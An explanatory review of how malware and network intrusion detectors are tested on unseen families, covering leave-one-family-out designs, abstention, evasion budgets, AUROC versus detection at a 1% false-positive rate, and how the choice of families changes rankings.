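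The second variant, MalNet-Tiny-Distinct, has no benign class, and its categories, which include spyware and riskware, all differ from the original five. A classifier trained only on the original classes cannot label any of these apps correctly, so Tran and colleagues trained the networks further on labelled apps from the new classes before testing them. With the original features, accuracy was then between 94.8% and 97.8%, compared with 81.4% to 93.3% on MalNet-Tiny-Common after the same kind of further training.

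Tran and colleagues had expected MalNet-Tiny-Distinct to be the harder of the two variants. The high scores show that the networks can learn new classes from labelled examples, which is useful for updating a classifier after a new threat is known. They don't show whether a detector would have caught the first samples of that threat. The classes are also less distinct than the name suggests, since apps labelled Dowgin appear in both variants under different categories.

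### One family at a time

*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) rotated through malware families, as a LOGO test does. It used the 57 families with at least 100 files in BODMAS, a collection of Windows malware from 2019 and 2020. For each family in turn, Rullo put the ten newest files in the test set and the five before them in the training set, and discarded the family's older files. In each run, the detector MalConv, which reads raw bytes, trained on those five files and the other 56 families, about 44,500 malicious files in all.

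MalConv caught all ten test files for 34 of the families and missed between one and nine for each of the other 23. Its worst result was on Vflooder, where it caught one file out of ten. Overall, it missed 60 of 570 files (10.5%) at an FPR below 1%. The pooled and family-averaged detection rates are both 89.5% because every family has ten test files. With so few files per family, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69%, so MalConv may still miss other files from the 34 families with perfect scores.

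This is a near hold-out, because five samples of the family remain in training. They are the five closest in time to the test files, so they may be the most similar. With the family removed entirely, MalConv would probably have missed more than 10.5%, but the experiment didn't measure how much more.

Some of the misses may have causes other than the lack of samples. On the full test set, where the other 56 families were well represented in training, MalConv's miss rate was still about ten times its false positive rate. The results may also be biased in the other direction, because the benign files came from Windows installations and MalConv may have learned the shortcut of recognising Microsoft's software.

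Rullo's aim was to repair these failures by adding artificial training examples. MalConv turns each file into 128 numbers before it decides. Phantomware, the method that gives the paper its name, takes the numbers g for a benign file and moves them towards the new family:

m = g + αΔ

Here Δ points from the average benign file to the average of the family's five samples, with more weight on the numbers, out of 128, that best separate the two groups. The factor α is a random value between 0.1 and 1, so the artificial examples range from close to benign files to most of the way toward the family's average. Rullo labelled 50 such examples as malware and retrained only the last layer of MalConv.

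After this the detector caught 558 of the 570 files, including all ten from Vflooder. But its FPR rose from below 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. With 100 benign files for each malicious one, an FPR of 8% means that about one alarm in nine is real, compared with almost one in two at 1%. Lowering MalConv's original threshold would also have caught more malware and raised more false alarms, so measuring what the artificial examples added would require comparing both versions at the same FPR.

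Earlier researchers sometimes held out a single family. In *Neurlux*, Jindal, Salls and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to detect malware from the reports that a sandbox, an isolated test machine, produces when it runs a file. When they left one family, Trojan.Viz.Gen.1, out of training, the network caught all 346 of that family's files. They took this as a sign that Neurlux can be used on malware nobody has analysed before.

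The 346 samples are good evidence about this family, for which the true detection rate is probably above 98%, but for a claim about new families in general, the sample size is one. In Rullo's experiment, someone who tested on only one of the 57 families, chosen at random, would have had a 60% chance of reporting a perfect score and with bad luck would have reported 10%, and neither score would have described the detector fairly.

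Trojan.Viz.Gen.1 also seems to have been an easy case. The network caught 96.6% of malware in ordinary cross-validation, so it did better on this unseen family than on families it had trained on. On a second dataset, its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 87.0%, which suggests that unfamiliar data did make it less accurate. Jindal and colleagues give no false positive rate for the held-out test.

Removing Trojan.Viz.Gen.1 from the training data may not have removed the whole family, either. The paper's list of the 25 largest families includes Symmi and FakeAlert twice each, under names that differ only in a number, as well as catch-all names such as "Win32:Malware-gen". Any related samples with names like these would have stayed in the training data.

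### Family classifiers and the option not to answer

A detector can still correctly label a file from an unseen family as malware, but a family classifier has no correct label for it. A classifier trained on K families computes a score for each one and assigns the file to the family with the highest score.

Joyce and colleagues trained the EMBER2024 family classifier on the 2,358 families with at least ten training files, then tested it on all test files with a family label, including files from other families. Its accuracy was 67.97%, but some of its errors were unavoidable because it could not identify families it was not trained on. The 2,709 files from new families account for about one percentage point of the lost accuracy, and files from families with fewer than ten training files add to that.

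The usual remedy is to let the classifier abstain. It names a family only if the highest score reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise answers "unknown". That is then the correct answer for files from a held-out family, and a LOGO test can measure how often the classifier gives it. This rate means little without the rate of abstention on files from known families, because a classifier that always answered "unknown" would be right about every new family. Raising τ increases both rates.

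When a classifier can abstain, its precision depends on the share of test files that come from families it doesn't cover. Suppose a classifier is tested on 900 files from known families and 100 from new ones. Without abstention, it names the family correctly for 720 files, or 72% of the total. With a threshold, it abstains on 70 of the new files and 200 of the known ones. It gets 665 of the remaining 730 right, a precision of 91%. If new families had made up half of the 1,000 files, the same classifier with the same threshold would have had a precision of only 69%.

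Wrong names are especially harmful in attribution, which means identifying the hacking group that made or used a piece of malware. Results from EMBER2024 suggest this is hard even for known groups. Joyce and colleagues trained a binary classifier for each of six groups to distinguish its files from all others. On average across the six groups, 76% of the files a classifier assigned to its group were tagged with that group, and the classifier found 55% of the group's files.

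Williams and colleagues, in their 2026 study of attribution to state-linked groups, also used binary classifiers, with a set for each group. This design makes abstention simple, because a file that every group's classifiers reject is treated as coming from outside the known groups. It also offers a tempting shortcut for a hold-out test. One could simulate an unknown group by switching off its classifiers and checking whether all the others reject its files.

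Such a test would be wrong for the same reason that Williams and colleagues had to retrain. If C is the unknown group among A, B and C, the classifiers for A and B have already been trained on C's files as negative examples, so their rejections would measure how well they fit the training data. With K groups, retraining for every excluded group means training K(K − 1) sets of classifiers instead of K, or 90 instead of 10 for ten groups.

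Even then, excluding a group does not necessarily exclude its code, because two groups can use the same tool. A file from the excluded group may then look very much like one from a group that stayed in. The classifier should abstain on such a file, but the file may contain little evidence that it came from a different group.

### Why the results differ so much

In these results, holding out families can leave a detector's score unchanged, lower it by 14 points, or lower it by an amount that can't be determined from the published figures. Much of this variation comes from the tests rather than the detectors.

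One reason is that new families differ in how much they share with old ones. If a family's author copied from known malware, a detector trained on the original has a good chance of catching it. Dambra and colleagues warn that using the same packer gives unrelated programs a similar structure, and that a detector may learn that structure instead of the malicious code. It would then catch a new family because of its packer, and would probably also flag benign programs that use the same one. None of these studies measured how similar each held-out family was to the training data, so it is hard to say how much of the detectors' success depends on this similarity.

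A detector can use only the similarities between families that its features capture. Two families can share no code and still change the same registry settings, which would help a dynamic detector but not one that looks for byte sequences. The best evidence for this is Dambra and colleagues' comparison of static and dynamic features, which kept the same training set and the same test set and changed only the features. Comparisons between studies are much weaker evidence, because nearly everything else changes too.

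The operating point, meaning the threshold and the resulting FPR, also varies between experiments. Dambra and colleagues don't fix an FPR, but it can be calculated from their other figures. Their test data for known families were half malicious and half benign, so accuracy is (D + 1 − FPR)/2, where D is the detection rate. Solving for the FPR gives about 4% for the static detector and 3% for the dynamic one. The static detector therefore did worse than the dynamic one on unseen families even though it was allowed more false alarms. Rullo's experiment reached 89.5% at an FPR below 1%. At 1%, the static detector would have caught less than its reported 81.5%, so the gap between the two results is larger than it looks.

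Studies also differ in how they choose families. Rullo required at least 100 files per family, which left only 57 of the 582 families in BODMAS but kept 91% of its malware. Dambra and colleagues instead tested on families with fewer than 100 files. EMBER2024 has families that appeared late and had at least ten files, and Jindal and colleagues chose a single large family. A minimum size makes each family's score more reliable, but every new family is small when it first appears, and it may never grow large if antivirus products catch it early. The large families in these tests may therefore be unlike the ones a detector most needs to catch. The choice of families can even change which of two detectors performs better, as happened in a study that grouped 184 families by difficulty.

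## What dropping attacks does to the result: a worked case from network intrusion detection

When a paper reports every detector's score on every family, readers can calculate how much the choice of families changes the result. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) reports these scores for network intrusion detectors and also tests the same detectors under evasion attacks. The detectors classify network flows, not malware files. A flow is a record of one exchange between two computers, summarised in numbers such as its duration and the number and size of the packets sent each way.

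The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zaro used an AI assistant to write and run the experiment code, so independent researchers need to reproduce the results. The code and the results of each run are public.

Zaro planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and added held-out families only to check that the substitute was realistic. The detectors caught almost all the altered attacks but missed most flows from several held-out families, so this mismatch became the subject of the paper.

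### Six families and four detectors

The flows come from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of benign and attack traffic recorded over five days. After removing duplicates, Zaro had about 1.7 million flows, most of them benign. Zaro used six families of attacks. Denial of service (DoS) overloads a machine so it can't answer legitimate requests, and distributed denial of service (DDoS) does this from many machines at once. Port scans look for open services, brute-force attacks guess passwords, botnet traffic connects infected machines to their controller, and web attacks exploit flaws in websites. Two other families had only 36 and 11 flows, and Zaro left them out of both training and testing.

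Two of the four detectors, a random forest and XGBoost, are sets of decision trees. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, as LightGBM does. The other two are small neural networks. The 1D-CNN slides filters along the list of features, and the FT-Transformer applies the attention mechanism of language models to tables of numbers. Zaro set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 20,000 benign flows, for an FPR of 1%. At these thresholds, all four caught at least 99.9% of new flows from families they had trained on.

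Zaro ran the whole experiment, including a LOGO test on all six families, five times with different random seeds, which changed the samples and the models' starting values. These are the average detection rates on the held-out families:

| Held-out family | Test flows per run | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
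| DDoS | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Brute force | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Family average | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

Some of these averages don't resemble any single run. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of port scans in two runs and 23% to 26% in the other three, enough to move its family average by about ten points. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. Whether a detector catches a new family can therefore depend on which flows were in its training sample. Results for botnet and web attacks, which have few test flows, vary so much that Zaro draws no conclusions about either family.

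### Rules for a shorter list of attacks

Let A be a set of attacks, which may be held-out families or evasion attacks, and let D_a be the detection rate on attack a. Suppose an evaluator reports results for only some attacks in A.

Dropping attacks can't lower worst-case robustness, measured as the lowest detection rate across the attacks, because every remaining rate was already in the full set. The lowest rate rises only if the evaluator drops the attack that produced it, or all such attacks if several tie. Dropping attacks also can't lower a stricter measure that counts a sample as caught only if the detector flags it under every evasion attack in the set.

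An average can move either way. If n attacks have an average detection rate M, removing attack a gives

M′ = M + (M − D_a) / (n − 1)

Dropping an attack raises the score if the detector handles that attack worse than average, and lowers it if the detector handles it better. Each removal changes the score more when the set has fewer attacks.

Dropping attacks can reverse a ranking. If detector X has a higher average than detector Y on the full list, Y can come out ahead on a shorter list if and only if it beats X on at least one attack, since the evaluator could report that attack alone. Otherwise, a shorter list can produce a tie but cannot put Y first. Rankings by lowest rate can also reverse, because removing an attack may raise one detector's minimum more than another's.

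Such reversals are common in other fields. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 language models by their average score on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models ranked first.

The choice between an average and a minimum also affects rankings. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 image classifiers on nine types of evasion attack at 20 strengths each. It scored each classifier's accuracy on an attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a model trained against that attack. The highest average score over the 180 attacks was 67.8, but the highest minimum was only 3.3. The three classifiers with the highest minimums ranked fourth to sixth by average.

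Dai and colleagues also found a case in which one type of attack determined the conclusion. As they trained a classifier for longer, its average score generally rose but its worst-case score fell. The fall came entirely from elastic attacks, which warp the image. The worst-case score for every other type improved. Without elastic attacks, the benchmark would have shown that longer training generally improved both scores.

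### Removing families from the table

The averages below apply these rules to Zaro's per-family results. They are arithmetic on the published means, without any retraining.

| Families counted | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| All except DDoS | 71.4% | 28.2% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Four largest | 76.0% | 53.0% | 27.5% | 28.2% |
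| DoS and DDoS | 99.4% | 99.0% | 52.2% | 51.9% |
| DDoS alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all six families, the random forest leads XGBoost by 36 points. On DoS and DDoS, the lead is less than half a point, and someone who tested only those two families would conclude that both detectors catch nearly every new attack. On DDoS alone, all four detectors are perfect. XGBoost doesn't have a higher detection rate than the random forest on any family, so no choice of families could put it ahead.

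The two neural networks do swap places. The 1D-CNN leads by 3.0 points on all six families, but the FT-Transformer leads by 0.7 points on the four largest. The 1D-CNN's lead comes from botnet and web attacks, where it is ahead by 10 to 11 points. Both leads are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The 95% interval for the 1D-CNN's detection of held-out botnet traffic extends 48 points either side of the mean, and even on brute force, with over 2,000 test flows, the FT-Transformer's interval extends 6 points either side. These results therefore can't establish which network is better at catching new families.

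The ranking by lowest family score is just as sensitive to the choice of attacks. The FT-Transformer leads the 1D-CNN 2.3% to 0.0% with brute force included, but trails it 3.8% to 4.3% when brute force is dropped.

Dropping the two small families also removes the average gain from a modification to XGBoost. Zaro trained a version that learned each known family as a separate class and flagged any flow it wasn't confident was benign. This raised the average detection rate on held-out families from 40.2% to 52.7%. Averaging only the four largest families gives 53.0% for the original and 52.4% for the modified version. Almost all of the 12.5-point improvement came from botnet traffic, where detection rose from 20.6% to 89.9% on 221 test flows per run.

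### A dropped family also leaves the training data

Deleting a row from the table doesn't change the models. But in a LOGO test, each family is also training data for all the other folds. If an evaluator removes DoS from the suite and reruns the test, the detector tested on held-out DDoS is no longer trained on DoS.

Write S for the full set of families and D(f | T) for the detection rate on family f after training on the set T. Dropping family g can then mean two different things:

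- With a fixed training pool, g stays in the training data of every other fold, and the evaluator only stops reporting its score. The result is the average of D(f | S − f) over the remaining families.
- With a shorter suite, g disappears from training as well. The result is the average of D(f | S − f − g) over the same families.

Selecting attacks changes the average from the original to the fixed-pool value, and training on less varied attacks changes it again, from the fixed-pool to the shorter-suite value. An evaluator who reports only the shorter-suite average combines both effects in one number.

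Omitting DoS attacks could raise or lower the 1D-CNN's average score, depending on whether DoS flows stay in the training data. The 1D-CNN misses nearly all held-out DoS flows, so dropping only that row from the results raises its average from 25.8% to 30.1%, a gain of about 4 points. But Zaro suspects that the detectors catch held-out DDoS because its traffic resembles the DoS flows still in training. In the extreme case where the 1D-CNN caught no DDoS without those flows, its average on the shorter suite would be 10.1%, about 16 points below the original, assuming no change on the other families.

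The last two rows of the table have the same problem. In a suite of only DoS and DDoS, each detector would train on a single attack family. With DDoS alone, there would be no malicious flows to train on. The 100% for DDoS comes from detectors that had trained on five other families, and an evaluator who quotes that figure has to mention those families.

Some direct evidence supports the link between DoS and DDoS. In *A Study on Transferability of Deep Learning Models for Network Intrusion Detection*, Ghosh, Jameel and El Gamal (2023) trained a neural network on one type of attack from CIC-IDS2017 at a time and tested it on the others. A model trained on Hulk, a DoS tool that floods a web server with requests, also detected DDoS, and one trained on DDoS detected Hulk. Training on GoldenEye, another DoS tool, also helped detect DDoS, but training on DDoS didn't help detect GoldenEye. In *The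 Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), a detector trained on DDoS data worked very well on DoS attacks recorded in other networks.

Zaro's neural networks don't entirely fit this pattern. Their training data included DDoS, but they detected only 4% of held-out DoS, even though Hulk makes up about 92% of the DoS flows in the data that Ghosh and colleagues used. The corrected data, the different networks or the strict 1% FPR could explain the difference, and it is hard to say which. Transfer between two families in one experiment evidently can't be assumed to occur in another.

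*A False Sense of Security?* (2022) measured the training effect more directly, using traffic from the control system of a gas pipeline. The dataset groups its attacks into seven categories, and the paper tested detectors trained on all categories but one and detectors trained on a single category. A random forest trained on every category except category 2 caught 55.8% of category 2 attacks, and one trained on category 1 alone caught 55.0%. Attacks in both categories send false pressure readings, and the other five categories seem to have added almost nothing to the detection of category 2. If an evaluator dropped category 1 from the suite, detection of category 2 would probably fall sharply.

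How broadly the evaluator defines a group has a similar effect. In the same experiments, the random forest caught 2.2% of category 4 when the whole category was missing from training. When only one of its 12 attack types was missing, detection of that type fell only slightly in most cases. Category 4 contains pairs of attacks that tamper with the same setting, so when one was left out, the other usually remained in training and helped the model detect it.

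Training on more classes of attack generally seems to help models detect classes absent from training, as it did in *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning* (2025). Removing families from a LOGO suite will therefore tend to lower the scores of those that remain, even when the choice of which families to remove would by itself raise the average.

Measuring both effects in Zaro's experiment would take little compute. A detector trained without two families f and g gives the missing results for both f and g, so six families require 15 additional training runs per detector and seed. One full run of the main experiments, with all five seeds and all the evasion attacks, took 76 minutes on a single GPU.

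### Removing evasion attacks

In the evasion tests, the attacker alters flows from known families to get them past the detector. Zaro let the attacker change 42 of the 82 features, mostly those that depend on what the attacker's own computer sends and when. The server's replies stay as they are. A budget ε limits each change. If x is the value of a feature and σ its standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, the attacker can multiply or divide 1 + |x| by at most exp(εσ). For a typical feature, this limit is a factor of 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5.0 at ε = 0.5.

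The neural networks were tested against four kinds of alteration. Random changes serve as a control. In a transferred attack, the attacker calculates which changes would lower the score of a separate model, hoping that they also work on the detector. A white-box attack does the same calculation on the detector itself. A black-box search changes one feature at a time and keeps every change that lowers the detector's score, so it requires access to the scores but not to the inside of the model.

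This is the lowest detection rate at ε = 0.5 as each kind joins the attack set:

| Attack set | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Plus transferred attacks | 75.8% | 97.3% |
| Plus white-box attacks | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| Plus black-box search | 18.7% | 66.7% |

If only transferred attacks were used, the 1D-CNN would still detect 75.8% of altered flows, and the FT-Transformer would look almost immune. An average over the attacks would also hide much of the weakness. Zaro ran five procedures on the 1D-CNN at this budget, counting two kinds of transferred attack. Including the random control, which is harmless, raises the average detection rate from 49% to 58% but leaves the minimum at 18.7%.

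The last step for the 1D-CNN, from 22.0% to 18.7%, may not be entirely due to the stronger attack. Zaro ran the slower black-box search on 2,253 flows per seed and the other attacks on 14,642. Botnet and web attacks make up 11% of the smaller sample and 2% of the larger one, and the neural networks are least robust on those two families. To compare attacks properly, an evaluator has to run them on the same flows.

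The budget matters even more than the choice of method. With ε limited to 0.2, the lowest detection rate is 90.9% for the 1D-CNN and 94.6% for the FT-Transformer. Zaro uses these figures as the main robustness scores and treats ε = 0.5 as a stress test, because few attackers could change their traffic that much and keep the attack working. That seems reasonable, but it raises the 1D-CNN's main score from 18.7% to 90.9%.

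The tree detectors' detection rates barely changed. Even at ε = 0.5, both caught over 99% of the altered flows under every attack, including a search designed for trees that tries values on either side of each point where a tree splits. Zaro also used an exact solver, which proved that at ε = 0.2 no permitted change would evade detection for at least 99.8% of the flows checked with the random forest and practically all of those checked with XGBoost. A better search within those limits could therefore hardly lower the detection rates, although an attacker who could alter more features might. Zaro thinks the trees may rely on features that the attacker can't alter, but hasn't verified this.

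Depending on the attack and budget, 74% to 93% of the altered flows are impossible because they break an arithmetic relation between features. For example, the bytes per second may no longer match the total bytes and the duration. When Zaro recalculated these values after every step, the lowest detection rate for ε up to 0.2 rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for the 1D-CNN and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for the FT-Transformer, which reversed their ranking again.

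Deleting finished results from a list can't lower their minimum, but Zaro ran new searches under different constraints, so the minimum could fall. A search that doesn't try every possibility can happen to do better the second time. Recalculated features may also have moved further than the budget would otherwise allow.

### Altered known attacks against new families

Zaro's main finding is that worst-case robustness at budgets up to 0.2 exceeds the average detection rate on held-out families by 24 to 72 percentage points. The random forest and XGBoost both have a robustness of 99.7%, but their average detection rates on held-out families are 76.2% and 40.2%, respectively. The FT-Transformer has a robustness of 94.6% and a detection rate of 22.8%. Robustness was higher than held-out detection for every detector in each of the five runs.

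The size of the gap depends on how one averages and on the data, and Zaro reports several variants:

| Gap in percentage points | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 23.5 | 59.5 | 65.0 | 71.8 |
| Robustness also averaged over families | 23.4 | 59.2 | 58.9 | 65.6 |
| Held-out detection on the four largest families | 23.6 | 46.7 | 63.3 | 66.3 |
| Held-out detection pooled over flows | 14.5 | 29.6 | 53.8 | 57.5 |
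| Split by time | 28.9 | 61.0 | 62.1 | not run |
| Second dataset | 16.5 | 28.1 | 67.9 | not run |

The main result is the gap between a pooled robustness score and a family-averaged held-out score. Averaging both scores over families is fairer, and it barely changes the gap for the trees but narrows it by about 6 points for the neural networks. Pooling the held-out flows narrows the gap for all four detectors, because DoS and DDoS make up 68% of those flows.

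For the split by time, Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each family and tested on the rest, because in the main experiment flows from the same attack session can be in both the training and test sets. This overlap inflates the scores on known attacks, and therefore the robustness scores, but it can't help with a family that is absent from training. With the split by time, the gap remained about as large. Separating whole sessions would be a stricter check, but nobody has done it yet.

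The second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, has the same six families, and Zaro tested three detectors on it with three seeds. The gap recurred, but detection rates for individual families were very different. XGBoost caught every held-out brute-force flow, compared with 4.2% in the first dataset. The 1D-CNN caught only 40.6% of held-out DDoS, which no detector had missed in the first dataset. How hard a family is to detect in one dataset therefore doesn't reliably predict how hard it will be in another.

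The gap also depends on which attacks are in each set. If only DoS and DDoS counted as new families, the random forest's held-out score would be 99.4%, almost equal to its robustness. If the robustness score included ε = 0.5, the 1D-CNN's robustness would be 18.7%, below its 25.8% on held-out families, making the gap negative. Neither choice would be very sensible, since the first ignores the harder families and the second assumes an unusually powerful attacker, but they show why the claim should state the perturbation budget and list the families used.

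Even if the two percentages differ, a more robust detector might still be better at detecting new families. Zaro found only weak support for this. Both measures rank the trees above the neural networks, but the two trees are equally robust and one catches almost twice as many held-out attacks as the other. The rank correlation between the measures is 0.60 (p = 0.21), though a comparison of only four detectors could easily miss a real relationship.

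The two measures probably differ because an altered flow stays close to the attack it came from, while a new family may be far from any known attack. Zaro also tried blending flows from two known families, which moves them further from either one. The detectors still caught 71% to 95% of the blends, far more than they caught of the held-out families on average, so the blends weren't a realistic substitute for new attacks either.

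Zaro lists several limits that could change the size of the gap. The attacks alter feature values, and no one has shown that real packets could produce each altered flow, even after the recalculation. The searches against the neural networks aren't exhaustive, so a better attack might lower their robustness and narrow the gap. The gap might also be wider in practice, because the attacker in these tests may query the detector freely and see exact scores, which few real systems would allow. The neural networks are small and trained for only ten passes over the data, so stronger ones may behave differently. Zaro didn't test any defences, such as training on altered attacks, which could raise robustness without improving detection of new families.

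### AUROC and detection at a 1% false-positive rate

The choice of metric can hide a failure on a new family as effectively as dropping the family from the test. For held-out port scans, XGBoost has an AUROC of 0.949 but detects only 9.7% of the flows at an FPR of 1%. This AUROC means that a port scan scores higher than 94.9% of benign flows on average, but it has to score higher than 99% of them to raise an alarm. If every port scan scored higher than 95% of benign flows and lower than the rest, the AUROC would be 0.95 and the detection rate would be zero.

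AUROC even reverses the order of the two tree detectors. Averaged over the six held-out families, it is 0.966 for XGBoost and 0.963 for the random forest, although the random forest has almost twice the detection rate. Zaro also tested an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce benign flows and flags those it reproduces badly. Its AUROC on DDoS was 0.959, but it caught only 0.6% of the attacks at an FPR of 1%, because benign traffic includes enough unusual flows to fill the top 1% of the scores.

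*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) held out botnet and infiltration traffic from CIC-IDS2017 together. Neither LightGBM nor a random forest caught any of the 159 held-out flows at its normal threshold, although LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.755. The F1 score, weighted by class size, stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test flows were benign.

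That random forest had an AUROC of 0.431, worse than guessing. Zaro's random forest caught 94.0% of held-out botnet flows at an FPR of 1%, which requires an AUROC of at least 0.93, so a different threshold can't explain the contrast. The choice of training families probably can't either, since neither detector had botnet or infiltration traffic in training and both had the other main families. The remaining possible causes are the features, the sampling and the corrections to the dataset, so a held-out score on "CIC-IDS2017 botnet" is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the data it comes from.

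## Choosing families by difficulty can change which detector ranks first

Zaro tested on the six attack families that had enough flows in the dataset. Researchers with hundreds of malware families can pick training and test families that make the task easier or harder. Patel, Lu and colleagues did this on purpose in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*. Their best detector stayed first at every level of difficulty, but the order of the other three changed.

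They wanted harder tests because good detectors are difficult to tell apart on ordinary ones. Antivirus companies care about differences of 0.1 percentage points, since their products run on hundreds of millions of machines. Academic researchers usually have only tens of thousands of complete programs, but Patel and colleagues estimated that detecting improvements in the best models would take over 30 million ordinary files. In *Evaluating Malware Classifiers on Unknown Malware Families*, Patel (2022) had already criticised tests that draw training and test files from similar families, and built a benchmark of unfamiliar malware.

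### The cross-family matrix

The malware came from VirusShare, a public collection, and the family labels came from AVClass. Patel and colleagues used the 184 most common families, with 8,000 training files and 2,000 test files from each. The benign files came from EMBER 2018, a predecessor of EMBER2024.

For each family, they trained the raw-byte network MalConv on that family's 8,000 files and 8,000 benign ones, then measured its detection rate on all 184 families. The results form a 184 by 184 matrix M, where M[t, v] is the share of family v's test files detected by the model trained only on family t. Low values across row t mean that training on family t does little to help the model detect other malware, while low values down column v mean that family v is hard to detect after training on almost any other family.

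This is nearly the opposite of a LOGO test, which would train on 183 families and test on one. Patel and colleagues also computed the matrix with XGBoost and found almost the same pattern, so the pattern probably reflects similarities between families and not just how one model behaves.

### Searching for a split of a given difficulty

The search looks for ten training families and ten test families whose detection rates in the matrix are all close to a target τ:

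1. List every pair (t, v) for which M[t, v] is within 0.05 of τ.
2. Draw a pair at random, with t as a candidate for training and v as a candidate for testing.
3. Keep the pair only if t also has a rate close to τ on every test family chosen so far, and every training family chosen so far has a rate close to τ on v.
4. Repeat until there are ten families on each side, with none on both.
5. If 1,000 attempts aren't enough, widen the tolerance by 0.05 and continue.

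Patel and colleagues used targets of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25 for easy, medium and hard splits, and made ten splits of each kind. Every split has 160,000 training files and 40,000 test files. Half of the test files are malicious, with 2,000 from each of ten malware families.

They then trained four detectors on each split. Besides MalConv and XGBoost, these were MalConvGCT, an extended version of MalConv, and a model that looks for sequences of six bytes. The table gives their accuracy:

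| Test | Byte sequences | MalConv | MalConvGCT | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 94.87% | 91.14% | 93.29% | 99.64% |
| Easy splits | 79.48% | 85.88% | 83.43% | 99.08% |
| Medium splits | 66.06% | 63.81% | 61.51% | 90.80% |
| Hard splits | 58.52% | 44.73% | 33.49% | 72.80% |

MalConvGCT beats MalConv by 2.2 points on the ordinary task but loses to it on all three constructed splits, by 2.5, 2.3 and 11.2 points. Anyone choosing between the two networks by their ordinary scores would have picked the one that did worse on unfamiliar families. The byte-sequence model ranks second on the ordinary task, last on the easy splits and second again on the other two.

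The published averages don't include any measure of how much the scores varied across the ten splits, so the small gaps on the easy and medium splits could be due to chance. The 11-point gap on the hard splits is more convincing.

### Why harder tests need fewer files

Suppose a new detector removes a quarter of XGBoost's errors. On the ordinary task, XGBoost misclassifies 0.36% of files, so the improvement is 0.09 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 61,000 test files per detector. On the hard splits, XGBoost misclassifies 27.2% of files, so the same proportional improvement is 6.8 percentage points, and about 600 files per detector are enough.

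This calculation assumes that the new detector removes the same share of errors on both tests, but a better way of recognising known families may be useless on new ones. The calculation also treats files as independent, but a detector tends to catch or miss files from the same family together. The 20,000 malicious test files in a split come from only ten families, so they contain much less information than 20,000 independent files would. This is a good reason to make several splits of similar difficulty and compare detectors across all of them, as Patel and colleagues recommend.

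They also tried two simpler ways of choosing families, but neither let them control the test's difficulty. To make an easy test, they trained MalConv on the families whose models had detected the most other malware on average, but its detection rates still varied enormously from one family to another. When they increased the number of training families from five to 35, the average detection rate rose and fell between 71% and 81%.

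For a hard test, they trained on the ten families whose models had detected the least malware from other families. MalConv learned those ten almost perfectly but detected almost no other malware. A test can't show which detector is better if they all fail or all pass.

### What a hard split measures

The score on a hard split depends on how hard the evaluator chose to make it. In Rullo's near hold-out test, for example, MalConv's detection rate would fall from 89.5% to 74% if the rate covered only the 23 families with at least one missed file. Both figures are correct, but the second uses families chosen by looking at the results.

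XGBoost's 72.80% is therefore not an estimate of how often it would misjudge new malware in use. That would require knowing how often new families are as unfamiliar as those in the hard splits, which cannot be inferred from the target of 0.25. The hard splits are more useful for comparing detectors than for predicting their performance.

The small number of training families probably lowers the scores as well. *On Malware Diversity and Similarity* (Vitale, 2025), a thesis that includes the experiments of Dambra and colleagues, reports how detection of unseen families changed as they added families to the training set. A static detector trained on 70 families classified 55.6% of the unseen files correctly, and one trained on 670 families classified 81.5%. For dynamic features, the figure rose from 83.1% with 70 families to 95.8% with 370, then fell to 89.8% with 670. More families also meant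 more training files, so these results don't isolate the effect of variety. Still, commercial detectors train on far more than ten families, and XGBoost would probably do better on the same test families if it were trained on that many.

A family can also be hard to detect because its malware label is debatable. The detector in *VOLTRON* caught 95.20% of malware from Android families absent from its training data, but it missed seven of the 54 test families entirely. Four of the seven, including ClickFraud and PDAspy, show behavior between benign and malicious. An evaluator looking for hard families would choose these, and the result would depend partly on whether they should count as malware.

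If AVClass gives one family two names, a model trained on files with one name should detect nearly all files with the other. A search for hard splits would reject that pair, while a search for easy splits might accept it, so hard splits are less prone to this kind of leak between training and test data.

### False alarms in the accuracy figures

The accuracy figures are puzzling. With half of the test files benign, accuracy is again (D + 1 − FPR)/2, so a detector that called every file benign would score 50%. To score 33.49%, MalConvGCT would need an FPR 33 points higher than its detection rate, which means flagging at least a third of benign files and a smaller share of malware.

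That is possible, but the figures for the constructed splits may really be detection rates. MalConvGCT's 83%, 62% and 33% are fairly close to the target detection rates of 90%, 50% and 25%. If they are detection rates, the table doesn't report false alarms on these splits, even though MalConvGCT twice went through a phase in training when it labelled every file as malware.

Under either reading, a difference in false positive rates could account for some of MalConv's lead over MalConvGCT. Comparing their detection rates at the same false positive rate would show whether it does.

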